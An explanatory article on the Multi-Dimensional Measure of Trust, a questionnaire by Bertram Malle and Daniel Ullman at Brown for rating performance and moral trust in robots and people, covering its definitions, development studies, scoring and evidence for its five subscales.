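# Human–robot trust research at Brown University and the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust

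## What do Malle and Ullman mean by trusting a robot?

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is a questionnaire on which people rate how trustworthy they find a robot, a person or some other agent. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, two psychologists then at Brown University, released a first version in 2019 and a second in 2020. It reflects the view that people can trust a robot both to do its job well and to act rightly. Few would dispute that people trust machines to work, but it is much less obvious that anyone can trust a machine morally.

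Malle studied blame, intention and the ways people explain behavior before he turned to robots. He and the computer scientist Michael Littman became co-directors of Brown's Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative (HCRI), which a group of faculty began around 2013, according to Brown University's *Robotics initiative gets University support* (2016). HCRI lists Ullman among its researchers. Ullman finished a doctoral thesis under Malle in 2021 and later moved to Meta Reality Labs. In one project, HCRI and the toy company Hasbro set out to turn a robotic pet into a helper for older people that could find lost objects and remind its owner to take medicine. HCRI's website was still online in July 2026, but its news posts are undated and none concerns 2025 or 2026, so it is hard to tell how active the group is now. Malle was still a Brown professor in May 2026, according to the Davis Institute for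 AI's *Bertram F. Malle*.

### Two older ideas of trust

People who study automation have mostly asked whether operators trust a system to be reliable and capable. One of the definitions of trust that robot researchers cite most comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described it as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. That definition could also cover trust in an agent's honesty or goodwill.

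Psychologists who study trust between people also ask about honesty, integrity and goodwill, because people have motives. A brilliant accountant who steals, for example, should not be trusted with money. Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Normal acts of irrational trust*, quote a definition by Denise Rousseau and colleagues that describes trust as an intention to accept vulnerability, based on positive expectations of another's intentions or behavior.

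The kind of trust that automation researchers had in mind is enough for a welding robot in a cage. Trust in a robot that talks to people in their homes is harder to explain, and researchers have not agreed on an account of it. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, surveyed 33 papers on robot experiments, published between the start of 2018 and the summer of 2019, and found no agreed definition of trust and no accepted way to test for it.

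### The definition, part by part

Malle and Ullman define trust as a relation between two parties in which one, the trustor, accepts vulnerability because they expect the future action of the other, the trustee, to have certain characteristics. These characteristics concern performance, morality or some mixture of the two. Malle and Ullman gave this definition in a chapter of *Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2021 book edited by Nam and Lyons. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about robots, reproduces the wording in its entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)*.

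Suppose an 80-year-old man has a robot in his kitchen that is more capable than the pet HCRI and Hasbro planned. The robot reminds him when to take his heart pills and brings him the right box.

He benefits from this, but a wrong box could put him in hospital. Malle starts from the same point in his 2025 talk *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, where he says that the trustee's future action promises some benefit but also exposes the trustor to harm. If a nurse checks every dose, the robot's mistakes do the man little harm, and he hardly needs to trust it.

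He accepts the risk because he expects the robot to bring the right box tonight. He expects this because he believes, for example, that the robot is accurate and does not skip evenings. These are the attributes in the definition, and they need not all be about skill. If the robot tells him that he has already had his evening dose, he needs it to be truthful as well as accurate.

Trust in this sense requires accepting risk as well as having a good opinion of the robot. The man may believe that it is accurate and honest and still count out his own pills. His good opinion is perceived trustworthiness, meaning the attributes a trustor believes the trustee has that make trusting it reasonable. People report this when they fill in the MDMT. In the 2025 talk, Malle treats trust as roughly an expectation of trustworthiness, which brings it very close to perceived trustworthiness but leaves out the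 acceptance of risk. A high score on the questionnaire does not show that the person would accept any risk by relying on the robot.

Trust is also different from reliance, which is behavior. If the man's eyesight has failed and nobody else can help, he will take what the robot brings him, whatever he thinks of it. A factory worker whose employer installs a robot may rely on it in the same way. Someone may also trust a robot fully but never use it, because their daughter has always handled their pills and likes doing so.

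### Why not simply ask?

Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, accept that a single question, "Do you trust X?", may be enough for a researcher who wants only an overall feeling. It is much quicker to ask, but it is vague for most other purposes. Two people might both rate a kitchen robot four out of seven, one because it is often late and the other because it has a microphone.

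"Do you trust X to do Y?" is better, and it may be enough when the researcher can state Y properly, as in "Do you trust this robot to bring the right box at eight o'clock?" But the man has made himself vulnerable to many possible actions, and nobody can list them all in advance. The robot might misread a label, give a false answer to save him worry, or pass on something he said about his son. Malle and Ullman therefore ask about attributes. Someone who thinks the robot is honest has an expectation that covers many separate Ys, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

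However, researchers can't tell from a rating of "honest" which action the respondent had in mind, if any. For a robot with one narrow job, a question about a specific action may well measure trust better.

### Performance trust and moral trust

Performance trust is the expectation that an agent is reliable and competent. *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), the first version of the questionnaire, called it "capacity trust." Moral trust is the expectation that an agent is ethical and sincere (or transparent) and, in the second version, also benevolent. *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman, 2021) arranges the attributes into five dimensions under two broad factors. This structure rests largely on studies in which people sorted trust-related words into groups.

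Malle explained most of these attributes in ordinary words in a podcast interview, Byford and Malle's *37. Social robots with Bertram Malle* (2019). Reliability is the least demanding. An industrial robot is reliable if it repeats the same movement without much deviation. Trusting a robot's capability goes further, because the trustor lets it try something slightly new based on what it seems able to do. The kitchen robot is reliable if it turns up every evening, and capable if it also copes when the pharmacy changes the packaging.

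Sincerity means that what an agent says or shows matches its internal state. Malle's example of a failure is a robot that says it is sad when it has nothing like a sad state. For the man in the kitchen, the robot is sincere if "you took it at noon" matches its own record. An agent is ethical, in Malle's sense, if it follows the norms and values that people expect of someone in its role. An ethical home helper, for instance, does not repeat to the neighbors what it overhears.

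Benevolence is concern for another's good. Malle and Ullman point out that people may trust someone to benefit them even if doing so slightly bends the rules. If a robot called the man's daughter against his instructions because he seemed unsteady, he might see the call as both kind and a breach of confidence. Because benevolence can conflict with norms in this way, there is good reason to distinguish it from other moral qualities.

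Law and Scheutz draw a similar line, between "performance-based" and "relation-based" trust, and give an example close to this one: a nursing home might welcome a robot as a companion but never let it sort a resident's pills. They cite Ullman and Malle's earlier work, and their relation-based trust borrows the words "sincere" and "ethical," so the similarity should not count as independent confirmation. They also place transparency on the performance side, whereas Malle and Ullman's second version treats Transparent as a moral attribute. The disagreement is partly about what the word means. Engineers usually call a system transparent when users can see how it works, but Malle and Ullman mean something closer to candor.

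Malle and Ullman's dimensions overlap with those in the best-known model of trust between people. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, writing about organizations in 1995, held that people see others as trustworthy to the extent that they see ability, benevolence and integrity in them. Ability matches Malle and Ullman's Competent, and benevolence appears in both schemes. Integrity, which for Mayer and colleagues means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, covers roughly what Malle and Ullman divide into Ethical and Transparent.

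The two models match less neatly on reliability. Mayer and colleagues treated consistent conduct as partly a sign of integrity, which makes sense for people, since a colleague who always turns up is keeping their word. Malle and Ullman put Reliable under performance, which makes sense for a machine that runs on a timer. But the MDMT is also for rating humans, and one of the original items, "someone you can count on," may not describe only performance when the trustee is human.

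### Does a machine have any morals to trust?

A skeptic could accept this account of trust for people but reject the moral half of it for robots. The skeptic would argue that a robot has no conscience or goodwill, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a ladder. If a ladder breaks, its owner may be hurt and angry, but the ladder hasn't betrayed anyone. On this view, it makes no sense to ask people to rate a robot's sincerity.

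In the 2025 talk, which was about language models, Malle shifts the question to whether people do treat such systems as agents with trustworthiness, and says research should find the conditions under which they do. Malle reports that 70% of people consider robots and AI suitable targets of blame. About 20% decline to judge robots on moral trustworthiness, and they decline more often the simpler the robot is or looks. So most people will give a moral rating, and those who refuse seem to base their refusal on something about the robot.

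This works as a defense of measuring perceived trustworthiness, since a psychologist can study what people believe about ghosts without believing in ghosts. The figures are weaker evidence about what people mean by their answers. Someone who calls the kitchen robot "sincere" may mean only that its messages are usually correct, in which case they are using a moral word to describe its performance. Blaming a robot is also not quite the same as expecting goodwill from it.

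The reply leaves open whether anybody *should* trust a robot morally. Malle, Fischer and colleagues address that question directly in a 2020 chapter, *Trust and the Discrepancy between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, which describes how a robot's outward features mislead people. Between humans, following someone's gaze is a sign of shared attention and understanding. A simple algorithm can make a robot follow a person's gaze without any understanding, but people still infer that it understands. The chapter concludes that trust based on such cues was unjustified for the robots of the time, which were no better at keeping secrets than a phone. A high moral trust score can therefore accurately measure a person's trust even when that trust is unjustified.

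### Or is the trust really in whoever sent the robot?

Another objection accepts that the trust is moral but doubts that it is trust in the robot. When the man wonders whether the kitchen robot will keep what he tells it private, he may be wondering about the company that supplied it. Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Social Triad Model* that trust in a robot involves a user, a robot and a deployer, which is whoever the user sees as responsible for the robot, such as an employer or a research team. Users can judge for themselves whether the robot is reliable, but when they judge its benevolence, they may be judging the deployer.

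Their main evidence comes from three attempts to run the same experiment, in which participants guided a robot arm to pull bolts out of narrow tubes. University staff and students took part with few worries. At a manufacturing firm without a union, workers feared that a poor score could count against them in layoffs. The researchers held workshops with the staff, promised to give the firm only aggregate data, and presented themselves rather than the firm as the people in charge. The worries eased, although the robot and the task had not changed. At a unionized aerospace firm already in a dispute over automation, workers dismissed the same assurances, and the study never started.

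Cameron and colleagues add a focus group in which eleven people built Lego models of care robots. At first the participants imagined a robot that would keep secrets better than a person. When they were asked to reverse their stories, they began to worry that someone else, such as a manager, could get at the secrets.

Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that none of this tests the model. The three workforces differed in much more than their view of the deployer, and the aerospace firm produced no data. The firm without a union provides the strongest evidence, because attitudes there changed while the robot stayed the same. But the workshops also taught people about robots and gave them a say in the study, and either could have changed their attitudes.

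The objection still points to a gap in Malle and Ullman's definition, which describes a relation between two parties and leaves out any third. Moral ratings remain meaningful despite this gap. If the man thinks his remarks will reach an insurer, a low rating for the robot correctly records what he expects to happen in his kitchen. But the rating cannot show where his suspicion comes from, and a designer who responded by giving the robot a kinder voice would be fixing the wrong thing. In 2025, Malle conceded part of the point by including a language model's owner in his list of conditions that might affect whether people see the model as morally trustworthy. The obvious remedy would be to have people rate the robot and the deployer separately. Cameron and colleagues call for a new scale that includes the deployer, possibly adapted from an existing one.

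### Some terms of measurement

Whether the distinctions above show up in people's answers is a statistical matter, and a few terms are needed to follow it.

An *item* is a word or phrase that a respondent rates, such as "skilled" or "sincere." A *subscale* is a set of items whose ratings researchers average into one score. In the first version of the MDMT, the items "sincere," "genuine," "candid" and "authentic" make up the Sincere subscale.

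*Internal consistency* is how closely the items of a subscale agree: whether people who rate a robot high on "candid" also tend to rate it high on "genuine." Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, where a value near 1 means close agreement. If a subscale has *k* items whose average correlation with one another is *r*, and the items vary about equally, then

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

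Adding items can raise alpha even when the items agree no more closely. Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.80, and eight with the same average correlation give 0.89. Alpha also doesn't show whether two subscales differ. The Reliable and Capable subscales could both have excellent alphas even if people made no distinction between "reliable" and "skilled".

*Principal components analysis* (PCA) finds the weighted combination of all the items that accounts for as much of the variation in people's ratings as possible, then the combination that accounts for most of what remains, and so on. Items whose ratings rise and fall together end up in the same component. If the moral items formed one component and the performance items another, that would suggest respondents were making two judgments. However, ratings can rise and fall together even when the items mean different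 things, just as people with long arms tend to have long legs.

*Validity* is whether a scale measures what it is meant to measure. The items in a subscale called Ethical might correlate almost perfectly yet measure only how much people like the robot. To rule that out, researchers can check whether the scores predict what people later do, or whether they change as expected when people learn something new about the robot. For example, learning that a robot lied should lower its sincerity score more than its skill score.

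## How was the questionnaire built, and how is it scored?

Malle and Ullman began work on the questionnaire in 2017 because they were unhappy with the trust measures robot researchers were using. Some took too long to fill in, some came from research on automation or on relations between people, and some had no theory behind them. They wanted something short that could measure trust in a person, a robot or even an animal. To find out which attributes to ask about, they ran three studies in which people judged words instead of robots.

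### Rating 62 words

Ullman and Malle (2018) reported the first study in *What Does it Mean to Trust a Robot?* They expected to find two kinds of trust. They collected 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled," "reliable," "honest" and "responsible," from the scientific literature and a thesaurus. Participants placed each one on a scale from capacity trust to personal trust. The instructions defined capacity trust as trust that an agent can complete a task, and personal trust as trust that it will not put you at risk.

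Ullman and Malle then used principal components analysis (PCA) to group the words whose placements shifted together from one participant to the next. After several rounds of analysis and selection, they were surprised to find four groups, which they named Capable (with words like "diligent" and "rigorous"), Reliable ("can depend on," "can count on"), Ethical ("principled," "scrupulous") and Sincere ("genuine," "truthful").

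A scale with two ends is an indirect way to find four groups. Participants' ratings of "diligent" and "rigorous" tended to depart from the average in the same direction, but no participant said that the two words belong together. The definition of personal trust also fits sincerity poorly, since a kitchen robot that brings the wrong pills puts the man at risk without being insincere.

### Sorting into named bins

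In the second study, Malle and Ullman asked about the groups more directly. They gave participants 32 trust words, many of them from the first study, and five filler words unrelated to trust, and had them sort the words into five bins. Four bins stood for types of person, each described by a single trait (Reliable, Capable, Sincere or Ethical), and the fifth was for anything else.

Participants mostly sorted the words into the bins the first study predicted. For the top words in each bin, between 51% and 88% of participants agreed on the placement. Random sorting would put a word in any given bin 20% of the time, so even 51% is well above chance.

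But the bins suggested to participants how to group the words. A person who sees a bin marked Sincere will look for words like "genuine" to put in it, even if they would not have made that category themselves. The study also could not reveal a fifth kind of trust, because anyone who felt that a word like "kind" belonged with none of the four traits would have had to put it with the fillers.

These two studies produced version 1 of the MDMT, which has four words for each of the four groups. According to the HRI Scale Database, version 1 meets eight of 13 guidelines for reporting how a questionnaire was developed. The missing information includes how Malle and Ullman settled on the number of groups and how they cut the list from 62 words to 32 and then 16. Without these details, others can't easily judge whether another reasonable analysis would have produced three or five groups.

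### Sorting without names

The third study, in Ullman's 2021 dissertation, removed the named bins. It also tested for benevolence, which the literature on trust between people had long included. Ullman gave 92 people 41 terms to sort into two to six bins, including some terms about goodwill, such as "kind" and "looks out for others." People named the bins only after they had finished sorting.

About three quarters of the participants (74%) used four or more bins, although using fewer would have been less work. The most common names were "moral" (30 people), "competent" (29), "honest" (28), "dependable" (23) and "caring" (21). These match the four earlier groups plus benevolence, and the next ten most common names fit the same five groups. All fifteen names were among the 41 terms that participants had just sorted, so many may simply have picked the word in each bin that best summed up the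 others.

For the main analysis, which did not depend on the names, Ullman counted how often people had put each pair of terms in the same bin. If 80 people put "candid" with "frank" and only ten put "candid" with "skilled," the first pair is close together and the second far apart. *K*-means then sorts the terms into clusters. It assigns each term to the nearest cluster center, recalculates the centers, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The researcher must choose the number of clusters in advance, so *k*-means alone can't show that five is the right number. However, Malle and Ullman report that PCA, network analysis and multidimensional scaling, which turns the counts into a map, also supported five.

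The fifth cluster depended partly on which words people had to sort. In the clusters that Malle showed in 2025, seven of the 41 terms are about kindness or care. *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier list of 20 words in its experiments. The only such word on that list was "benevolent," one of its ten moral words, and one word can't form a cluster. Half a dozen words about discretion might likewise have produced a sixth cluster. Still, participants were free to put "kind" in the same bin as "moral," and on the whole they didn't. That is fair evidence that people distinguish benevolence from the rest of morality, but weaker evidence that trust has exactly five parts.

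### Words are not robots

Sorting studies can show how people organize the concept of trustworthiness, but not how they judge a particular robot, because the task doesn't include one. Someone who met the kitchen robot yesterday may have no basis for rating it differently on "skilled" and "dependable," even if they would never put the two words in the same bin. Malle and Ullman accept that people may make finer distinctions within the concept than they do when judging any given agent. Only ratings of actual agents can show whether this is so.

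The second study is also limited because its bins described types of person. People may sort human character this way without applying every distinction to machines.

### The two versions

Malle and Ullman released version 2 in May 2020, before Ullman had finished the dissertation. A list of its items is hard to find. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust – version 2* (2024) lists it as meeting only three of the 13 guidelines, but that entry assesses a short workshop paper, which doesn't print the items and leaves much of the detail to the dissertation. Malle's 2025 slides show the 20 words, and the clusters from the third study indicate which subscale each belongs to. *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure* (2023), a study of people working with an AI partner, lists the same eight words for performance.

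| Kind of trust | Version 1 (2019), 16 items | Version 2 (2020), 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance ("capacity" in version 1) | Reliable: reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | Reliable: reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | Capable: capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | Competent: competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical: ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | Ethical: ethical, moral, principled, has integrity |
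| Moral | Sincere: sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | Transparent: transparent, sincere, genuine, candid |
| Moral | (none) | Benevolent: benevolent, kind, considerate, goodwill |

The revised version keeps 13 of the original 16 items. The Capable subscale is now called Competent, but its words are the same, so researchers can compare its scores directly across versions. "Dependable" replaces "someone you can count on," which is awkward to ask about a machine. The Sincere subscale is now called Transparent and keeps three of its four words. If a respondent takes "transparent" in the engineering sense, the other three words still suggest candor. Neither version includes "honest" or "truthful," although "honest" was one of the names people most often gave their bins.

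Moral trust scores are harder to compare between versions. In version 1, Ethical and Sincere each contribute half of the score. In version 2, if a researcher averages all twelve moral items, Benevolent contributes a third. Suppose the kitchen robot is scrupulous and truthful but brusque, and the man gives it 6 on every ethical and transparent item but 3 on every benevolent one. Its moral trust score is 5. On version 1 it would probably have been about 6, even though his opinion of the robot is the same.

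### Filling it in

Respondents rate how well each word describes the agent, from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very"). Every item has a "Does Not Fit" option. The manual for version 1, by Ullman and Malle, recommends showing the items in blocks of four, one from each subscale. Someone who saw "sincere," "genuine," "candid" and "authentic" in a row might repeat the same answer, which would raise Cronbach's alpha without improving the measurement.

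The MDMT's eight-point scale has no midpoint, which is useful because people may choose a midpoint when they think a word doesn't apply to robots. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues had people rate trust words on a seven-point scale with "Neither disagree nor agree" at its center. People chose that answer more often for words that many others considered inapplicable to robots. On another questionnaire, which ran from 0% to 100%, they chose 0% more often for such items. Both patterns held whether or not people could opt out of rating an item. A very low rating may therefore also mean that a word doesn't apply, so a 0 for "sincere" on the MDMT could mean either that the robot is insincere or that sincerity makes no sense for it.

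Researchers don't always keep the original 0-to-7 scale. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a study of playful deception, used all five subscales of version 2 but asked people to rate their agreement from 1 to 7. The researchers in the AI partner study dropped the 0 so that the MDMT would match another seven-point questionnaire. A score of 4 is the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale but slightly above the midpoint of a 0-to-7 scale. Rescaling would align the numbers, but "strongly disagree that the robot is kind" would still not be quite the same answer as "not at all kind."

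### Using only part of it

The manual for version 1 allows researchers to use some subscales and leave out others. Malle and Ullman suggest that the performance subscales may be enough for a self-driving car, while a social robot that talks may need the moral ones too. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, thought that the option to decline items also made the questionnaire easier to adapt to automation. *Intent-Handover* (2025), a study of robots handing objects to people, used the Competent, Reliable and Benevolent subscales from version 2. That choice is sensible for a robot arm that might hand over a tool unsafely, but the Benevolent subscale covers only part of moral trust, and a study that omits the moral subscales can't show whether people distrust the robot morally.

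There is also a ten-item short form, with two items from each of the five subscales. Malle and Ullman recommend it for studies that measure trust repeatedly, where people filling in the same 20 items each time might stop thinking about their answers. They report that it still has good statistical properties. However, two items give a rougher score than four. If the items' average correlation is 0.5, Cronbach's alpha drops from 0.80 with four items to 0.67 with two. A single "Does Not Fit" also leaves only one item to score the subscale.

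### When answers are missing

"Does Not Fit" counts as a missing answer, not a zero, so a subscale score is the average of the remaining ratings. Scoring is less straightforward when someone declines several items, because few ratings are left to average.

Suppose the man with the kitchen robot fills in version 1. He rates the robot 5 for "ethical," 5 for "respectable," 4 for "principled" and 6 for "has integrity," which gives an Ethical score of 5. He rates it 2 for "candid" because it was evasive about a missed dose. He marks "sincere," "genuine" and "authentic" as "Does Not Fit" because he thinks no machine can be any of these. His Sincere score is therefore 2.

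There are two ways to get a moral trust score from this. Averaging the five ratings he gave produces

(5 + 5 + 4 + 6 + 2) / 5 = 4.4.

Averaging the two subscale scores produces

(5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5.

The manual prescribes averaging over the items, which gives 4.4. Averaging the two subscale scores would give the same result if no answers were missing, because the subscales are equally long. With these missing answers, Ethical counts for four fifths of the score under the manual's method, but averaging the subscale scores would make the single rating of "candid" count for half. Neither method is obviously right, and the manual sets no minimum number of answers for a usable score.

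Suppose his neighbor has the same opinion of the robot but doesn't object to the words. She gives the same four ethical ratings and rates every sincere item 2. Her moral trust score is 28 / 8 = 3.5, nearly a point lower than his, only because he refused to answer three questions.

Declining items can also make it look as if someone's trust has changed. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle had people complete the 16 items before and after a robot's behavior changed, and compared the two sets of ratings. Suppose the man declined three items the first time, rated them all 2 the second time, and kept his other ratings the same. A researcher who averaged each set of ratings before subtracting would find that his moral trust had fallen from 4.4 to 3.5.

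It can also distort comparisons between robots, since people decline moral items more often for simpler robots. Suppose ten people rate a humanoid robot's morals, and six give it a 5 while four give it a 1, for an average of 3.4. They then rate a plain robot arm. The same six give it a 5, but the other four mark every item "Does Not Fit." The arm's average is 5, so it appears more trusted than the humanoid, but only because the four people who gave the humanoid low ratings are not counted in the arm's average.

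Chita-Tegmark and colleagues looked for this kind of distortion and didn't find it. They required some participants to rate every word and let others opt out, and the two groups' average trust scores did not differ significantly. For the moral words, both groups averaged 4.03 when the robot was guiding people out of a burning building, and the averages were 3.43 and 3.20 when it was playing a computer game. Each group had only 30 to 35 people, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference. They also tested only two robots in two situations.

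Even so, they recommend that researchers offer the option and consider the answers when reporting and interpreting results, mainly because people who do rate a robot on an awkward word often reinterpret it first, and not all in the same way. One participant reasoned that robots have no emotions, so even when they say something dishonest, "it is honest to them." Others called a robot genuine because they couldn't see how it could be anything else. Reporting how many people declined each item, for each robot, at least lets readers see which words caused trouble.

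A plain count still doesn't show why people declined. The man rejected "sincere" because he thinks no machine can be sincere. Someone else might reject it because this robot never speaks, or because they have seen too little of the robot to tell. The MDMT has one option for all three reasons, but Chita-Tegmark and colleagues suggest a separate option for each.

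## Do the subscales measure different things?

If the subscales measure different things, ratings on one should be able to change without the others changing. Ullman and Malle tested this in a 2019 experiment, *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, by changing one fact about an imaginary robot and looking at which ratings changed.

### The airport robot

Ullman and Malle recruited 798 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They dropped 39 for poor-quality answers and analyzed the other 759. Each participant read about one robot, which worked in an airport, a bar, a nuclear reactor facility or an airplane, and rated it on the 16 items of version 1. They then read that the robot's behavior had changed, and rated it again.

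The airport robot was a security officer that selected suspicious travelers for full-body pat-downs. A month later it had improved or got worse in one respect:

| Dimension | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Completes its task 10 times out of 10, up from 7 | Completes its task 4 times out of 10, down from 7 |
| Capable | Selects travelers by itself | Selects travelers only after a supervisor prompts it |
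| Ethical | Complies with all of the airport's procedures, up from most | Disregards the procedures |
| Sincere | Communicates the reason for its choice | Does not communicate the real reason |

Combining four scenarios, four dimensions and two directions of change gave 32 versions of the story, and about 25 people read each one. The subscales had good internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of .92 for Reliable, .92 for Capable, .81 for Ethical and .79 for Sincere.

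To measure how strongly each subscale reacted, Ullman and Malle calculated how far each person's score had moved and then used eta squared:

η² = variation between groups / total variation.

Here, one group read good news about the robot and the other read bad news. η² would be 1 if a person's group exactly predicted how far their score moved, and 0 if it didn't help predict this at all. It was .43 for Reliable, .39 for Capable, and .17 for both Ethical and Sincere. The news clearly affected scores on all four subscales, but η² was more than twice as large for the performance subscales as for the moral ones.

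### Why the result fits two kinds of trust better than four

Scores on the subscales also changed in response to information about qualities other than their own. Reliable and Capable rose and fell together, and so did Ethical and Sincere. When Ullman and Malle ran a PCA on the changes in the 16 items, they found two components. One contained all eight performance items and accounted for 35.2% of the variation, while the other contained all eight moral items and accounted for 29.4%. This split is good evidence that people were making at least two judgments.

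This is much weaker evidence that participants were making *only* two distinctions. The stories about capability and sincerity barely changed ratings, with η² between 0 and .03, while the stories about reliability and ethics reached .24 and .23. Because the capability stories had so little effect, Capable ratings had little chance to separate from Reliable ratings. The wording of the stories may explain the weak effects. A robot that waits for a supervisor's prompt isn't obviously less skilled than one that doesn't, and a robot can explain a pat-down without being especially sincere.

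The experiment didn't find four dimensions, but it wasn't a fair test of whether there are four. Ullman and Malle were cautious even about two. They noted that the performance and moral ratings had followed rather similar patterns, and they claimed only "partial support" for the idea that trust has several dimensions.

### The evidence for five

The final study in Ullman's 2021 dissertation provides the best evidence for finer distinctions. Participants again received new information about a robot or human agent, this time about each of the five dimensions of version 2. Malle and Ullman report that all five subscales responded differently depending on the kind of information.

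The results form a grid, with five kinds of news down the side and five subscales across the top. If the subscales are distinct, the biggest changes should lie on the diagonal, where the news matches the subscale. The Benevolent subscale met this standard. News about kindness changed it more than it changed any other subscale, and no other kind of news, such as news about reliability or sincerity, changed it as much.

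Both comparisons are necessary. If Benevolent were more sensitive than the other subscales, it might change the most whatever people learned. Stories about kindness might also change every subscale the most if they were more vivid than the other stories. Neither explanation would produce the full diagonal pattern, in which each kind of story has its largest effect on the matching subscale.

An explanation less favorable to the measure is that people who read that a robot did something kind, and are then asked whether it is "kind," may just be matching the question to the story. But even this requires them to distinguish kindness from honesty when they rate an agent, and the 2019 experiment had not shown that people do.

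In his 2025 talk, Malle reported that trust in humans, robots and AI responds to evidence specific to each of the five dimensions. No journal article had yet presented this work in full, and the talk's slides list a paper by Ullman and Malle on the "multi-dimensionality of human-robot trust" as in preparation. The 2019 experiment appeared as a two-page conference paper, and the dissertation is in Brown's online repository. Malle and Ullman's 2023 workshop paper describes the dissertation's final study in one paragraph, without effect sizes. Effect sizes matter here because a subscale could respond most to evidence about its own dimension but almost as much to evidence about the others.

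### Why do the scores stay so close together?

The five dimensions are hard to tell apart when researchers use the MDMT in ordinary studies. Malle and Ullman acknowledge that the subscales often correlate above .50 and that PCA typically yields only two factors. One reason may be that people make fewer distinctions when judging a particular agent than when sorting words. Malle and Ullman also point out that PCA groups correlated items together, so it may be a poor way to decide whether correlated subscales are distinct.

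Some arithmetic supports them on this. In the 2019 analysis, the two components were the only ones with an eigenvalue above 1, which means that each accounted for more variation than a single average item does. Take the four Reliable items and the four Capable items. An alpha of .92 implies that the items within each subscale correlate at about .74 on average. Call the average correlation between a Reliable item and a Capable item *b*. If the correlations are roughly even, the component that separates the two subscales has an eigenvalue of

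1 + 3(0.74) − 4*b* = 3.22 − 4*b*.

The component's eigenvalue is above 1 only if *b* is below about .56. If *b* were .60, the eigenvalue would be .82, below the cutoff, even though the items would still correlate more strongly within each subscale than across the two.

PCA can therefore miss a real distinction. But it would also find two components if people made no distinction between "reliable" and "skilled," so this defense leaves the five dimensions possible but adds no evidence for them. Malle and Ullman suggest testing predictive validity instead. For example, a researcher could test whether the Benevolent score predicts something the Ethical score doesn't, such as whether the man with the kitchen robot tells it about a fall he has hidden from his daughter. The dissertation's final study shows that news changes the scores, but not that the scores predict behavior. Malle and Ullman add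 that robot research has few established standards for checking a new questionnaire, so researchers will have to improve the standards and the questionnaires together.

Two subscales that correlate at .50 can still measure different things. Measurement error lowers correlations, and the usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. With alphas of .80, a correlation of .50 becomes about .63, well below the 1 that would mean the two subscales measured the same thing.

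A study using another questionnaire found a correlation much closer to 1. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults rate a chatbot on an eleven-item trust-in-AI scale based on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence and integrity correlated at .966 after correction for measurement error, so the researchers combined them into "human-like trust," which they kept separate from "functionality trust."

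Their result is evidence against separating Benevolent from Ethical, but it has limits. People rated the chatbot after reading one short description and before interacting with it, so they had little reason to think it was kind but unprincipled, or principled but unkind. The scale's integrity dimension also includes reliability, which belongs to performance in the MDMT.

The same study supports the broader division between performance trust and moral trust. Some participants read that the chatbot was American and others read that it was Chinese, but both groups then talked to the same model. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and left functionality trust unchanged. Performance trust and moral trust should produce this kind of split, and it appeared on a questionnaire that Malle and Ullman did not write.

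### Do the moral words apply to robots at all?

People also separate the two kinds of trust when they choose "Does Not Fit" instead of giving a rating. Malle and Ullman report that simpler robots routinely get more of these answers, especially on the moral subscales. This evidence doesn't depend on how ratings correlate, so the problem with PCA doesn't affect it.

Chita-Tegmark and colleagues studied whether people think the items in trust questionnaires apply to robots. Malle cites their work for the finding that people decline to answer items more often when a robot looks simpler. These refusals support a division between performance and morality, but researchers would need to report them for each moral subscale to show whether benevolence is a separate part of morality.

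An average moral trust rating also leaves out the people who decline to judge robots morally. Malle puts them at about 20%, which is too many to treat as noise.

Prahl (2025) went further in *Mortal vs. Machine* and left benevolence out. Prahl's scale for comparing trust in humans and robots has two factors: ability, which covers competence and reliability, and value congruence, which is whether the agent's priorities and trade-offs match one's own. The man with the kitchen robot might think it able but too quick to put his safety above his privacy, and he could say so without attributing feelings to it.

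Prahl excludes benevolence because current robots can't have genuine goodwill and because existing items about it lead many people to drop out. Robots' lack of goodwill is no reason to avoid asking whether people *perceive* it, and designers of companion robots might badly want to know. The dropout is a better reason, because if many people skip the benevolence items for a robot but answer them for a human coworker, the two averages describe different groups of people, which defeats the purpose of the comparison.

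### How other researchers rate the questionnaire

The HRI Scale Database rates version 1 of the MDMT at 62% and version 2 at 23%, based on the guidelines it counts as met. Version 2 rates lower because the short 2023 paper reports little, not because the questionnaire is worse. Even for that paper, the rating is slightly too low, because the database marks it as reporting no measure of reliability, although Malle and Ullman give a range of alphas from the .70s to the .90s. A more serious gap is that the database records no test of validity in the papers it rated for either version, though the 2019 experiment and the dissertation's final study partly fill that gap.

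Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, found 62 questionnaires that researchers had used to measure trust in machines. The MDMT is not among the 12 they listed as most used or influential, or among the 15 questionnaires with several factors that they judged to have reported enough evidence of reliability and validity. Its absence is weak evidence about its quality, because their search ended in June 2021 and they warn that they may have missed newer questionnaires used mainly by one research group.

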